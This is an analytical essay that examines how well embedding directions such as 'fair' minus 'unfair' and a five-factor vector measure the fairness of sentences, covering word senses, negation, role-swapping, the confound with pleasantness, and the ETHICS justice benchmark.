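Changing the direction raised accuracy by 18 points, and changing the encoder raised it by another 15.5. The empty row matters because an encoder that helps the five-factor vector that much might also help fair minus unfair. Sentence-BERT's training on contradictions gives some reason to expect this. The study shows the simple difference failing on whole sentences in only one encoder, released in 2018.

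The experiment would need only one more subtraction and 200 dot products. But the article does not name the Sentence-BERT model, and many models go by that name, so anyone filling in the row would also have to rerun the five-factor vector. *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?* (Fitz, 2023) uses the same collection of sentences with newer OpenAI embeddings, but tests only the five-factor vector.

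### Training a classifier on the five scores

Adding the five scores loses information, because a sentence that scores high on benefit and low on responsibility can have the same total as one that is middling on both. Izzidien and colleagues therefore also trained a logistic regression on the five separate cosine similarities. This simple classifier learns a weight for each input and a cut-off from labelled examples. Its F1 score was 86.2 with the Universal Sentence Encoder and 100 with Sentence-BERT.

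Both figures come from only 25 to 29 test sentences, since the researchers describe the test split of the 200 sentences as 1:7. Their other figures for the first encoder, precision and recall of 88.0 each and an F1 of 86.2, fit together if they are averages over the fair and the unfair class. They can't describe a single class, because its F1 would lie between its precision and its recall. Suppose the test had 29 sentences, 17 of one class and 12 of the other, and the classifier got only four wrong, all from the class of 17. Average precision would then be 87.5%, average recall 88.2%, and average F1 and accuracy both 86.2%, which match the printed figures after rounding.

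If the researchers calculated it that way, 86.2 is not comparable with the untrained five-factor vector's 79.8, which counts only the fair class. The untrained vector's F1 averaged over both classes is 81.4, so the gain from training would be about five points. The 29 test sentences are too few to confirm that gain, because getting 25 of them right is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 69% to 95%, a range that includes the untrained vector's 81.5%.

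The perfect score with Sentence-BERT is no more informative. The untrained vector already had 97% accuracy, and a method with that accuracy would get all 29 sentences right about 40% of the time.

Before training the classifier, the researchers reduced the five scores to their principal components, keeping enough to capture 95% of the variation between sentences. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the first component captured 56% and the next three 18%, 15% and 8%, so the classifier needed four. With Sentence-BERT, the first captured 97%, so the classifier that scored 100 used only one number per sentence.

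So in Sentence-BERT the five factors are barely distinct on this list. Unless one score varies far more than the rest, all five rise and fall together, and a sentence that scores as responsible also scores as joyous, beneficial and rewarded. One well-chosen pair might then sort the list about as well as five. That pair could conceivably be "it was fair" and "it was unfair", which makes the missing result a more serious gap.

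### The same failure with single words

The other evidence against fair minus unfair comes from word vectors. In the 2021 forerunner, Izzidien used GloVe vectors of 300 numbers each and a list of verbs that earlier researchers had sorted into things to do and things not to do. On a shortlist of 34 verbs, the direction from "unfair" to "fair" put a number of them on the wrong side of zero. Izzidien plots these errors but doesn't count them in the text. The verbs' scores had almost no correlation (0.047) with those of a sentiment analyser, which suggests that the errors were serious. The verbs range from "hug" and "thank" to "poison" and "murder", so a direction that separated the two groups would almost certainly correlate with sentiment.

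Izzidien replaced the pair with a vector built from eight words, which became the model for the five-factor vector:

(responsibility − irresponsibility) + (joy − pain) + (beneficial − harmful) + (liberty − prison)

This method sorted all 34 verbs correctly. On a longer list of 188, it correctly classified 89 of the 96 good verbs and 91 of the 92 bad ones, for an F1 of 95.7. The only bad verb it misclassified was "destroy", by a small margin, and the good verbs it misclassified include "nuzzle" and "schmooze". With word2vec vectors trained on Google News instead of GloVe, F1 was 97.

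This test also required combining the pairs. With only the liberty and prison pair, "damage" scored as fair, and it still did after Izzidien added the responsibility pair. "Murder" scored as worse than "slander" only when the joy and pain pair was included.

These scores are much higher than those for sentences in the Universal Sentence Encoder, but the task is easier and the list has some strange entries. "Joy" is one of the eight words in the vector and also the verb with the highest score on the test. The lowest score went to "gangrene", which is not an act. Izzidien also misreports an F1 of 0.97 for a version that uses "accountable" instead of "responsibility". The table for that version has the same counts as the original, which give an F1 of 0.957.

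Small changes in wording affected the results. Replacing "joy" with "joyous" corrected the label of "destroy", cut the number of missed good verbs from seven to five, and moved "murder" and "rape" closer to the bottom of the ranking, where most people would put them. Izzidien made the change to see its effect, and noted the question of who decides on the correct wording. The five-factor vector of 2022 also uses "joyous", so its phrases may come partly from earlier trial and error on verbs, although it was tested on new sentences.

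Izzidien also tried the eight-word vector on sentences by adding up the vectors of their main words. This method mislabelled three of 18 variations on "boy kick baby". The worst was "boy kick baby happily", which scored 0.054, higher than "boy help baby" at 0.047. Izzidien recommended moving to sentence encoders, as the 2022 study did.

The same paper also suggested asking whether a person would wish the act on themselves. Izzidien and Stillwell (2021), in *The Golden Rule as a Heuristic to Measure the Fairness of Texts*, tried this with ALBERT, a language model that fills in missing words. For a sentence about a murder, they gave it "a man would ... like to be murdered", and it filled in "not", which counts as unfair. This test would also count deserved punishment as unfair, because hackers do not wish to be arrested either. For "The police arrested the hacker", they therefore changed the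 question to whether a hacker is happy being hacked, and the model filled in "never". This change works only if someone already knows which offence the arrest was for. Izzidien and Stillwell give a handful of such examples but no accuracy on a list of sentences, so the golden rule cannot be compared with either direction.

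## How wording misleads the score

Izzidien and colleagues suggest two reasons why the fair-minus-unfair direction scores some sentences wrongly. People use "fair" in several senses, and some fair acts mostly come up in text about wrongdoing. Other research on embeddings points to four more: opposites lie close together, negation has too little effect, embeddings can lose who did what to whom, and one pair of anchors is a very small sample. Each cause should produce a different kind of error, which a builder can check for with a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the thing under test.

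### The senses of "fair"

"Fair" can mean just, but it can also mean moderate ("a fair amount"), mediocre ("good, fair or poor"), pale, dry and sunny, or a market with rides. "Unfair" has almost none of these extra senses; for example, people don't describe rainy weather or dark hair as unfair. Subtracting the vector for "unfair" from the vector for "fair" therefore leaves the extra senses in the result.

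A word vector is roughly an average over all the ways people use the word. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60% of the uses of "fair" are about justice. If j is the vector that "fair" would have with only that sense, o the vector for its other senses, and u the vector for "unfair", then

fair − unfair = 0.6j + 0.4o − u = 0.6(j − u) + 0.4(o − u)

The first term is the contrast the builder wants. The second contrasts injustice with a mixture of unrelated meanings of "fair" (good weather, fairgrounds and middling exam results). It moves sentences about those topics towards "fair", whether or not they describe fair treatment.

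Sentence encoders can use context to work out which sense of a word applies, but "it was fair" provides hardly any. It could describe a verdict or the weather. "It was unfair" is much clearer, so the two anchors differ in specificity as well as meaning. A longer anchor such as "the decision was fair to everyone involved" would help. Changing the word to "just" probably wouldn't, since "just" often means "only" or "a moment ago". Izzidien had a similar problem in 2021 with "reward" minus "sanction", because a sanction can be a penalty or a permission. He used "liberty" and "prison" instead.

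One minimal pair for testing this fault is "The man robbed the woman at the office" and "The man robbed the woman at the carnival". The location doesn't change how fair the robbery is, so a clearly higher score for the second sentence would suggest that the fairground sense of "fair" is affecting the score. A third version, set at a birthday party, would test whether a cheerful location unrelated to fairgrounds has the same effect. Izzidien and colleagues didn't measure how much of the direction's error comes from these extra senses.

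### Opposites that lie close together

Another problem is that embeddings can place opposites close together, because opposites often appear in the same contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", where "hot" and "cold" have the same neighbouring words. Newer embeddings still have this problem. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, compared synonyms with antonyms in models ranging from word2vec to OpenAI's text-embedding-3 family and found a similar spread of cosine similarities for both. Tosun and Ezerceli (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, grouped 15 million Turkish terms by meaning and found that requiring a higher similarity often failed to keep opposites out of the same group. For whole sentences, one encoder tested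 by Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, gave a cosine of 0.96 to two opposite medical instructions, one beginning "withhold the study drug" and the other "administer the study drug".

If the two anchors are very close, their difference is short, and small quirks of wording can make up a large part of it. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a close paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". In one encoder, GTE-base, the cosine was 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase. For embeddings of length 1, those cosines correspond to distances of 0.35 and 0.60, so the paraphrase moved the embedding 1.7 times as far as the negation did.

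"It was fair" and "it was unfair" avoid most of this problem because their wording is almost the same. Subtracting their embeddings may also be useful even if the two are close together. Luisto quotes a hypothesis that opposites agree on most dimensions and differ on a few, which vary from pair to pair. If so, subtraction cancels the large shared part and leaves a short but useful remainder.

Some evidence suggests that models still encode which words are opposites. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that cosine similarity was a poor guide to which words were antonyms, but that probes trained on the models' internal activations could identify them. Luisto tried to separate antonym pairs from synonym pairs using OpenAI's larger model. A logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, was right about half the time, while a small neural network was right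 85% and 91% of the time on two splits of the data. So there seems to be no single direction for "being opposites". This isn't evidence against a fairness direction, which only has to work for one pair of opposites.

Counter-fitting, an older method, pushes opposites apart by adjusting finished word vectors with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. Sentence-BERT's training on contradictions should have a similar effect on sentences. Newer encoders are not necessarily better at detecting a swapped antonym. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) suggests that older ones such as Sentence-BERT and the Universal Sentence Encoder may be particularly good at it, because their training contrasts sentences with each other.

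To test whether wording misleads the score, a builder can score "The judge was fair to the tenant", its opposite, "The judge was unfair to the tenant", and its paraphrase, "The judge treated the tenant fairly". The difference in score between the opposites should be many times the difference between the paraphrases. A direction that fails on these sentences, which state fairness or unfairness outright, is unlikely to do well on sentences that only imply it.

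### Negation

In the Universal Sentence Encoder, "responsible" is closer to "not responsible" than to "irresponsible". The preprint by Izzidien and Stillwell reports similarities of 0.89 and 0.65, and the journal article reports lower values in the same order. Izzidien and colleagues consider "not responsible" and "irresponsible" similar in meaning, so they take the gap as a warning that comparing embeddings is not the same as comparing meanings. But the example is ambiguous, because "not responsible" often means "not to blame" or "not in charge", which even a perfect encoder should place some distance from "irresponsible".

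Cao ran a much larger test on recent encoders from the GTE, BGE, E5 and mxbai families. The data were sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether the original sentence was closer to its partner or to its negation.

| Human rating of the pair | How often the negation was closer than the partner |
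|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 99% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 23% |

The first row is unsurprising, since a negated sentence still keeps the topic. The second is more informative, because 0.6 on this scale means that two sentences are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. The encoders therefore penalized negation about as much as a missing detail.

Frias argues that ordinary tests make the fault look worse than it is. People usually negate a sentence by adding or changing a word or two, but they paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. Frias measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both sentences. It was about 0.72 between a sentence and its negated version and 0.06 between a sentence and a full paraphrase. An encoder that responds strongly to wording will rate the negated version as more similar than the paraphrase,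 even if it also responds to negation.

To separate the two effects, Frias wrote 80 pairs in which overlap and meaning varied independently, and ran them through nine encoder set-ups. AUROC here is the chance that a pair with the same meaning gets a higher similarity than a pair with opposite meanings, and guessing gives 0.5. With the natural mismatch in overlap, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 comparisons, so every reversal scored as more similar than every restatement. With overlap held equal, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. The two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 at telling complete reversals from paraphrases. These figures are rough because each task had only ten pairs of each kind, but they are hard to reconcile with the common claim that embeddings cannot represent negation.

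*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines how the word "not" changes an embedding, using text encoders from models that match captions to images. Subtracting the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" left a vector about 31% as long as the embedding. These vectors pointed in similar directions for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62. A shift of 31% is easy to miss with a similarity measure, because the embeddings of "X" and "not X" still have a cosine of about 0.95 if both have length 1.

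A consistent "not" vector is bad news for a fairness score. Negation should lower the score of "The guard helped the prisoner" and raise the score of "The guard hit the prisoner". But if "not" adds the same vector n to every sentence, it changes every score by the same amount, d · n. With invented numbers and a shift of −0.10:

| Sentence | Original score | Score with "did not" | Which way it should move |
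|---|---|---|---|
| The guard helped the prisoner | +0.20 | +0.10 | down |
| The guard hit the prisoner | −0.20 | −0.30 | up |

One of the two sentences always moves the wrong way, and only the part of the shift that varies with the verb can correct this. When many vectors have an average cosine of 0.62 with one another, about 62% of their squared length lies along a shared direction, which leaves 38% for everything that varies. If sentence encoders behave like these caption encoders, any correction has to come from that 38%.

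The five-factor vector may also penalize negation. One of its pairs is "it was beneficial to society" minus "it was not beneficial to society", and part of that difference is the absence of "not". A sentence about restraint, such as "The guard did not hit the prisoner", could lose points just for containing "not".

The four guard sentences, two plain and two negated, are a better test than a single minimal pair because they show whether the scores move in opposite directions. The preprint's list of 200 sentences contains no negated sentences.

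Training can improve how models handle negation, up to a point. The NevIR search benchmark gives a model pairs of queries that depend on negation, and the model must rank the texts correctly for both queries in a pair. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, according to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025). *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) found that encoders which embed each text separately reached about 50% after training on the benchmark. Cross-encoders, which process the query and the text together, reached about 75%, but they don't produce embeddings of single sentences, so they can't be used to build a direction.

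Cao reweights the embedding dimensions without changing the encoder. For each dimension, Cao measures how much more it contributes to the similarity of paraphrases than to the similarity of a sentence and its negation, then gives more weight to the dimensions where this gap is largest. This clearly improved performance on negation tasks, and the original weights remain available for tasks where topic matters more. Such corrections are worth testing on text from a new source, because one that Frias fitted for word overlap had a balanced accuracy of 75% on one separate set of texts but only 53% on another.

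### Association and evaluation

Izzidien and colleagues guess that "the man excused the visitor" scored low because excusing implies an offence. If so, "forgave", "acquitted", "compensated" and "rescued" might score low for the same reason. The co-occurrence counts record that these words appear near descriptions of harm, but not that the act was a response to the harm.

This is a hypothesis about one sentence in one encoder, and the researchers did not test it. Someone could test it by scoring "The man forgave the visitor", "The man welcomed the visitor" and "The man accused the visitor". Forgiving and welcoming are both kind, while forgiving and accusing both imply an offence. If the hypothesis is right, the sentence about forgiving should score closer to the one about accusing than its meaning justifies.

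Other results fit the same explanation. In Izzidien's test on single verbs, changing "joy" to "joyous" moved "care" to the unfair side, with a score of −0.014. "Care" often appears in text about illness and old age. The consequence pair tends to put fair acts on the side of prison and punishment, perhaps for a similar reason. The preprint's list of fair acts includes "The judge freed the prisoner" and "The soldier saved the prisoners", where the word "prisoner" alone could pull the score in that direction. Other features of these words could also explain the scores.

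Encoders that are more sensitive to context should make fewer of these mistakes. The five-factor vector correctly classified more of the fair acts with Sentence-BERT than with the Universal Sentence Encoder, but the list contains few verbs like "excused", so it's a weak test of this fault.

Izzidien and colleagues also worry about text that evaluates an act wrongly. If enough writers called it responsible to hurt people because of their skin colour, a direction built from "responsible" would reflect that judgement. A more accurate encoder would only reproduce the prejudice in its training text more faithfully.

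### Who did what to whom

Izzidien's experiment with GloVe added up word vectors, so "boy kick baby" and "baby kick boy" would have the same score. Each word also raises or lowers the total regardless of its role, as these scores from the eight-word vector show.

| Words | Score |
|---|---|
| boy kick baby | −0.006 |
| boy kick baby happily | 0.054 |
| boy help baby | 0.047 |
| boy help baby happily | 0.098 |
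| footballer kick baby | −0.017 |
| footballer kick footballer | −0.050 |
| footballer help footballer | −0.004 |

Adding "happily" raised the score for kicking by 0.06 and for helping by 0.05, although kicking a baby is worse if the kicker enjoys it. A footballer who kicks a baby also scores better than one who kicks another footballer, apparently because "baby" is a more positive word. Most people would consider kicking the baby worse.

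Sentence encoders receive the words in order, but the averaging version of the Universal Sentence Encoder, which Izzidien and colleagues appear to have used, largely ignores that order. Their test was unlikely to expose this weakness, because the verb alone is enough to predict the label for nearly every sentence on the preprint's list. The list includes five pairs of sentences with the roles swapped, such as "The Americans helped the Russians" and "The Russians helped the Americans", but both sentences in each pair have the same label.

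In 2021, Izzidien proposed a more demanding test, comparing a court jailing a criminal with a criminal jailing a court, but did not report running it. Nobody can jail a court, so an encoder might score the second sentence differently just because it is odd. "The policewoman handcuffed the kidnapper" and "The kidnapper handcuffed the policewoman" are both plausible, but only the first is fair. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) includes a list of swaps, such as "The dog bit the mailman" and its reverse, but few of them turn a fair act into an unfair one.

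Newer encoders do seem to record grammatical roles. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reconstructs the embeddings of simple sentences from their words, each labelled as subject, verb or object. The training sentences never had "professor" as a subject or "engineer" as an object, and several other nouns were missing from one role. On sentences with these unfamiliar combinations, the reconstruction still explained 95% of the variation in the embeddings on average, and 93.5% for Qwen3 Embedding 8B. Much of that variation depends on which words a sentence contains, so the figure doesn't show how strongly roles affect an embedding.

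Recording the roles may still not be enough. Suppose an embedding is simply the sum of one vector for the subject, one for the verb and one for the object, with a different vector for "thief" as subject and "thief" as object. The score of a sentence is then a sum of three numbers. Now take four sentences:

- The court jailed the thief. (fair)
- The court compensated the victim. (fair)
- The court jailed the victim. (unfair)
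- The court compensated the thief. (unfair)

The two fair sentences contain exactly the same words, in the same roles, as the two unfair ones. Their scores must therefore have the same total:

score(jailed thief) + score(compensated victim) = score(jailed victim) + score(compensated thief)

If both fair sentences score above the cut-off, at least one of the unfair sentences must too. This is true for every direction and every cut-off, so better anchors cannot solve it. To avoid this, the encoder has to represent the combination of verb and object as more than their sum. Reconstructing an embedding from words and roles relies on much the same kind of sum, so the 95% figure suggests that combinations account for only a small part of these embeddings. That small part might be enough if a direction captured it, and the four court sentences are a quick way to test this.

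### One pair of anchors

The remaining problem is the choice of anchor words. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 sets of seed words, which researchers use to define a concept in embedding space, from 18 papers on bias. In one comparison, they used word vectors trained on book reviews to measure how close several published sets of words for women were to a vector for unpleasantness. The sets gave consistent results with reviews of romance novels, but the results varied widely with reviews of history and biography. A large ready-made model trained on Google News showed similar variation. A researcher could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same reviews by picking a different published set. Antoniak and Mimno call seeds "brittle but unavoidable". They tested only word vectors but expect the problem to extend to newer embeddings.

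Most of those lists contain many words. The fair-minus-unfair direction has only one anchor word on each side, so it can't show how much the result depends on which words were chosen. Izzidien's verb test shows that an accuracy figure can hide this dependence. Replacing "responsibility" with "dutiful" changed the F1 score only from 95.7 to 97.4, and Izzidien took this as a sign that similar words give similar results. But the errors were quite different. The original vector mislabelled seven good verbs and one bad verb, while the new one mislabelled one good verb and four bad ones.

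Encoders also vary in how much they respond to small changes in the input. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) tested the effect of placing a short prompt, such as "Represent the semantic concept:", before a single word. Prompts improved the match between the embeddings and human ratings of word similarity by 0.04 to 0.73, depending on the model. The developers of commercial encoders do not publish enough about their training for a builder to predict this effect, so the builder has to test the chosen model.

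A builder could estimate the error by comparing difference vectors from two pairs of anchors, such as "it was fair" minus "it was unfair" and "they acted fairly" minus "they acted unfairly". Suppose each vector is the true fairness direction plus an error of the same length, and the errors are unrelated to each other and to fairness. The two vectors would then have a cosine of only 0.5 with each other, and each would have a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction. A low cosine between the vectors would be a clear warning, but a high one would be only partly reassuring, because both pairs use the same root word and may share its faults.

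The next check is whether the scores themselves change. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) checks directions and scores separately when following a concept through several years of posts. It measures the cosine between each year's direction and the direction for the whole period, and it also checks whether the anchor words stay in the same order. Both checks would work equally well for reworded anchors. Even if two directions have a cosine of 0.9, a sentence with a cosine of 0.1 to the first could have any cosine from −0.34 to 0.52 with the second. Most sentences would move far less, but fairness scores tend to be small, so a builder should count how many labels change when the anchors are reworded, as well as measure the angle between the directions.

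## Whether the score measures fairness or only pleasantness

A score that measured only how pleasant a sentence sounds could do well on the test by Izzidien and colleagues, because most of the fair acts on their list are nice and most of the unfair ones are violent. Of the 100 fair sentences listed in Izzidien and Stillwell's preprint, 18 say only that somebody loved, liked, adored or admired somebody, as in "The girl adored the actor", and another eight say that somebody thanked somebody. The 36 illustrative sentences include "The groom serenaded the bride" and "The woman picnicked with the man". All of these are pleasant, but few people would pick them as examples of fairness. Of the unfair sentences, 21 say that somebody killed, murdered, executed or assassinated somebody, and many others describe torture, stabbing or assault.

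A few sentences do depend on fairness, such as "The professor cheated the students" and "The lawyer bribed the judge". But the list of unfair acts also includes "The lady rejected the man" and "The man rejected the lady". Rejection hurts, but it usually isn't unfair, since nobody has a right to another person's affection. The labels themselves may therefore partly reflect pleasantness.

### Correlations with sentiment tools

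To check whether their scores measured only pleasantness, Izzidien and colleagues compared them with those of two sentiment analysers, programs that estimate how positive or negative a text is. VADER looks up each word in a dictionary of positive and negative terms. The other uses RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT. Across the 200 sentences, the five-factor vector's scores correlated at 0.66 with VADER's and 0.62 with RoBERTa's. The researchers expected some overlap, because fair acts tend to be pleasant, and they took the 0.66 correlation as a sign that their vector captures more than sentiment.

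Squaring 0.66 gives 0.44, so about 56% of the variation in the five-factor scores has no linear relation to VADER's. Some of that remainder could be fairness, but it could also be noise. Suppose that two scores x and y both measure pleasantness p and nothing else, each with its own random error:

x = p + e₁ and y = p + e₂

If p accounts for 66% of the variance of each score, their correlation is 0.66. The reported figure is therefore compatible with a vector that carries no information about fairness. It would help to know the correlation between VADER and RoBERTa on the same sentences, which the article doesn't give. If it is also about 0.65, the five-factor vector agrees with each of them about as well as another sentiment tool would.

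A higher correlation wouldn't have settled the question either. Fairness and pleasantness go together on this list, so even a perfect measure of fairness would correlate strongly with sentiment. The correlation within the 100 fair sentences would be more informative. They all have the same label, so a strong correlation there would be harder to explain by fairness.

For single words, Izzidien similarly found that the eight-word vector had a correlation with VADER of 0.85 on the shortlist of 34 verbs and 0.71 on the longer list of 188. The good verbs on the shortlist include leisure activities such as "picnic", "brunch" and "sightsee". "Fair" minus "unfair" had a correlation of only 0.047, but it also misclassified a number of the verbs, so the low correlation doesn't make it a purer measure of fairness. It does suggest that pleasantness doesn't dominate the simple difference in GloVe, so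 the errors there probably have other causes, such as the extra senses of "fair". For whole sentences, the researchers compared only the five-factor vector with sentiment, so nobody knows whether "it was fair" minus "it was unfair" behaves the same way.

They also ran the comparison only with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Sentence-BERT would have been more revealing, because a single component, probably good versus bad, accounts for 97% of the variance in its five factor scores.

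*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) gives some independent support for this reading. The researchers built 28 directions from opposites such as "kind" and "cruel", using the vectors that Google's Gemma 3 models assign to single tokens. Three components captured 40 to 55% of the variation in where 301 words fell along these directions. The components resembled good versus bad, strong versus weak and active versus passive, which psychologists have found in human ratings of words since the 1950s. Many scales that sound distinct therefore overlap heavily, for people as well as models. The researchers' survey also included a scale from "deserving" to "undeserving", which is closer to fairness than most, but they left it out of the 28 directions because they couldn't find enough pairs of opposites.

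### The sentences that sentiment tools miss

Izzidien and colleagues also give four sentences that VADER gets wrong and the five-factor vector gets right.

| Sentence | Correct label | VADER | Five-factor vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury convicted the innocent | unfair | +0.34 | −0.168 |
| The army executed the innocent | unfair | +0.34 | −0.232 |
| The man scratched the baby | unfair | 0.00 | −0.150 |
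| The manager helped the bullied | fair | −0.62 | +0.131 |

VADER's mistakes seem to come from gaps in its dictionary. It scored no word in the first sentence as negative, so it evidently counted "innocent" as positive and "convicted" as neutral. A person asked only how pleasant these events sound would call the first three unpleasant and probably the fourth pleasant. Fairness and pleasantness match in all four sentences, so a better measure of pleasantness would also classify them correctly.

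RoBERTa's results support this. It correctly rated the sentences about the execution and the scratched baby as negative. It rated the jury sentence 0.19 negative, 0.71 neutral and 0.10 positive, which the researchers count as a mistake. But subtracting the negative figure from the positive one gives −0.09, which is on the unfair side. The only clear error left is the sentence about the manager who helped the bullied.

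Four chosen examples are also weak evidence about 200 sentences. The researchers don't report how many of the 200 either tool would classify correctly, although that number would be the natural baseline for the five-factor vector's 81.5%. They also don't give a score for "The court convicted the criminal", the sentence they use to introduce the problem. That sentence is fair and unpleasant, so it would have been a much better test than any of the four in the table.

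### Crossing fairness with pleasantness

The way to separate the two qualities is to write sentences for all four combinations.

| | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | The teacher gave the prize to the best singer | The manager promoted his nephew over better candidates |
| Unpleasant | The court convicted the burglar | The jury convicted the innocent man |

A score that measures only pleasantness classifies the prize and innocent-man sentences correctly, because fairness and pleasantness agree in them, but misclassifies the nephew and burglar sentences, where they disagree. Its accuracy is therefore the share of sentences in which the two qualities agree. That is 50% if the set has equal numbers of all four kinds, and 95% if the qualities agree in 95% of the sentences. A score that measures only fairness would be 100% accurate on both sets.

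In the preprint's list, the fair sentences are mostly pleasant and the unfair ones mostly unpleasant. None of the fair sentences describes a deserved punishment, and the closest example of a pleasant injustice is the lawyer bribing the judge. Even the five-factor vector's 97% accuracy with Sentence-BERT therefore can't show whether it measures fairness or pleasantness.

Accuracy can also hide a real but weak fairness signal. Suppose the four kinds of sentence had these average scores (the numbers are invented):

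| | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Unpleasant | −0.02 | −0.10 |

With a cut-off at zero, the burglar's conviction would typically count as unfair and the nephew's promotion as fair, just as with a pure pleasantness score. Yet fair sentences score 0.08 higher than unfair ones in both rows, and pleasant sentences score 0.14 higher than unpleasant ones in both columns. The direction therefore responds to fairness, but almost twice as strongly to pleasantness. A builder should report both differences as well as the accuracy.

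The same verbs should appear in both columns, as "convicted" does here, so that the verb alone doesn't identify the column. The four court sentences used earlier to test combinations of words meet this condition. Jailing the thief is fair and unpleasant, compensating the victim is fair and pleasant, jailing the victim is unfair and unpleasant, and compensating the thief is unfair and pleasant.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, used a similar design to test whether language models confuse moral goodness with other kinds of goodness. They took 17 acts, from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medication, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. The correlation between morality and grammar ratings was 0.05 for people but 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar rating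 of −3.77 to a well-formed sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water. Its moral ratings matched people's almost perfectly and were barely affected by grammar, so a test of moral ratings alone would have missed the problem. The researchers found it only because they varied the two qualities independently and asked about both.

A four-way test of fairness needs many sentences of each kind. With 50, the margin of error on the accuracy for one kind can reach 14 percentage points, and the maximum falls to about 7 with 200.

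### Baselines, new wordings and human ratings

A builder should also compare the fairness direction with a sentiment direction from the same encoder, such as "it was pleasant" minus "it was unpleasant". This is a better baseline than VADER because it differs from the fairness direction only in its anchors. One of the five factors, "it was joyous" minus "it was sad", is already close to a sentiment direction. Izzidien and colleagues plotted its scores on the 36 illustrative sentences but give no accuracy for it on the 200. If that pair alone reached 97% with Sentence-BERT, the other four would have almost nothing to add. For the activations of large language models, a possible comparison is the "good news" direction in *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026). Adding it to the activations makes neutral prompts more positive.

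Half of the list is full of violence and the other half has almost none, so many directions unrelated to fairness might separate the two halves reasonably well. To check this, a builder could take the differences between a thousand random pairs of unrelated sentences, score the list with each, and count how many separate the halves as well as the fairness direction does. A random difference has no intended "fair" end, so the builder should try both signs for each and keep the better result.

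These comparisons should use a measure that doesn't depend on where zero falls, such as AUROC, which here is the chance that a random fair sentence scores higher than a random unfair one. Under the earlier assumption of bell-curve scores, the published error counts imply an AUROC of about 0.71 for fair minus unfair and 0.91 for the five-factor vector, both with the Universal Sentence Encoder. It would be more informative to calculate AUROC separately for pleasant and unpleasant sentences. If the score measures only pleasantness, AUROC should fall to around 0.5 in both groups, provided that the fair and unfair sentences in each group are equally pleasant.

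The test sentences also need more variety. Twelve of the 200 in the preprint use "killed", ten use "loved" and eight use "thanked". "Peter killed Joe", "Susan killed Joe" and "David killed Michael" differ only in the names, so the list provides less evidence than 200 separate tests would. A builder who trains a classifier should put all the sentences with a given verb in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the classifier can do well by memorizing which verbs are bad.

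Finally, people who didn't write the sentences should rate them, with one group rating fairness and a different group rating pleasantness. Cho and colleagues used separate groups for morality and grammar, so that nobody's answer to one question could influence their answer to the other. With both sets of ratings, a builder can calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how closely the score s follows fairness f after accounting for pleasantness p:

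r(s, f given p) = (r_sf − r_sp × r_fp) / √((1 − r_sp²)(1 − r_fp²))

Suppose the score correlates 0.60 with the fairness ratings and 0.66 with the pleasantness ratings, and the two sets of ratings correlate 0.90 with each other. The partial correlation between the score and fairness, controlling for pleasantness, is then only 0.02, so pleasantness explains nearly all of the relationship. If the score's correlation with fairness were 0.70 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.32, so a modest change in the raw correlation can change the conclusion. Errors in the pleasantness ratings can also leave some of the effect of pleasantness in the partial correlation, which is another reason to use a balanced set rather than rely on the formula.

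Cho and colleagues also confirmed that their moral direction did not correlate with human ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals or the wetness of weather. This check would be easy to copy.

### Justice in the ETHICS dataset

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset that includes a much larger collection of fairness judgements, with about 27,000 examples about justice. These examples cover impartiality, which means treating similar cases alike, and desert, or what people deserve. For impartiality, crowd workers described how someone usually treats another person, then wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable explanations for treating that person differently. For desert, workers wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable claims that somebody deserves something, keeping the wording of all four as similar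 as possible.

In one group of four examples, the speaker expects a boyfriend to take them to dinner. "It's our anniversary" and "it's my birthday" count as reasonable grounds, while "his brother passed away" and "I cheated on him" do not. A model gets credit for a group only if it judges all four examples correctly. Guessing would achieve this about 6% of the time.

| Model | Ordinary test | Hard test |
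|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 10.3% | 6.6% |
| GPT-3, shown a few examples | 15.2% | 11.9% |
| BERT-large | 32.7% | 11.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.7% | 38.0% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 59.9% | 38.2% |

Every model except GPT-3 had been trained on the dataset's own examples. Even with that training, averaged word vectors did little better than guessing, although similar vectors had sorted Izzidien's verbs almost perfectly. This suggests that the verb lists were an easy test. The models are from 2020 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

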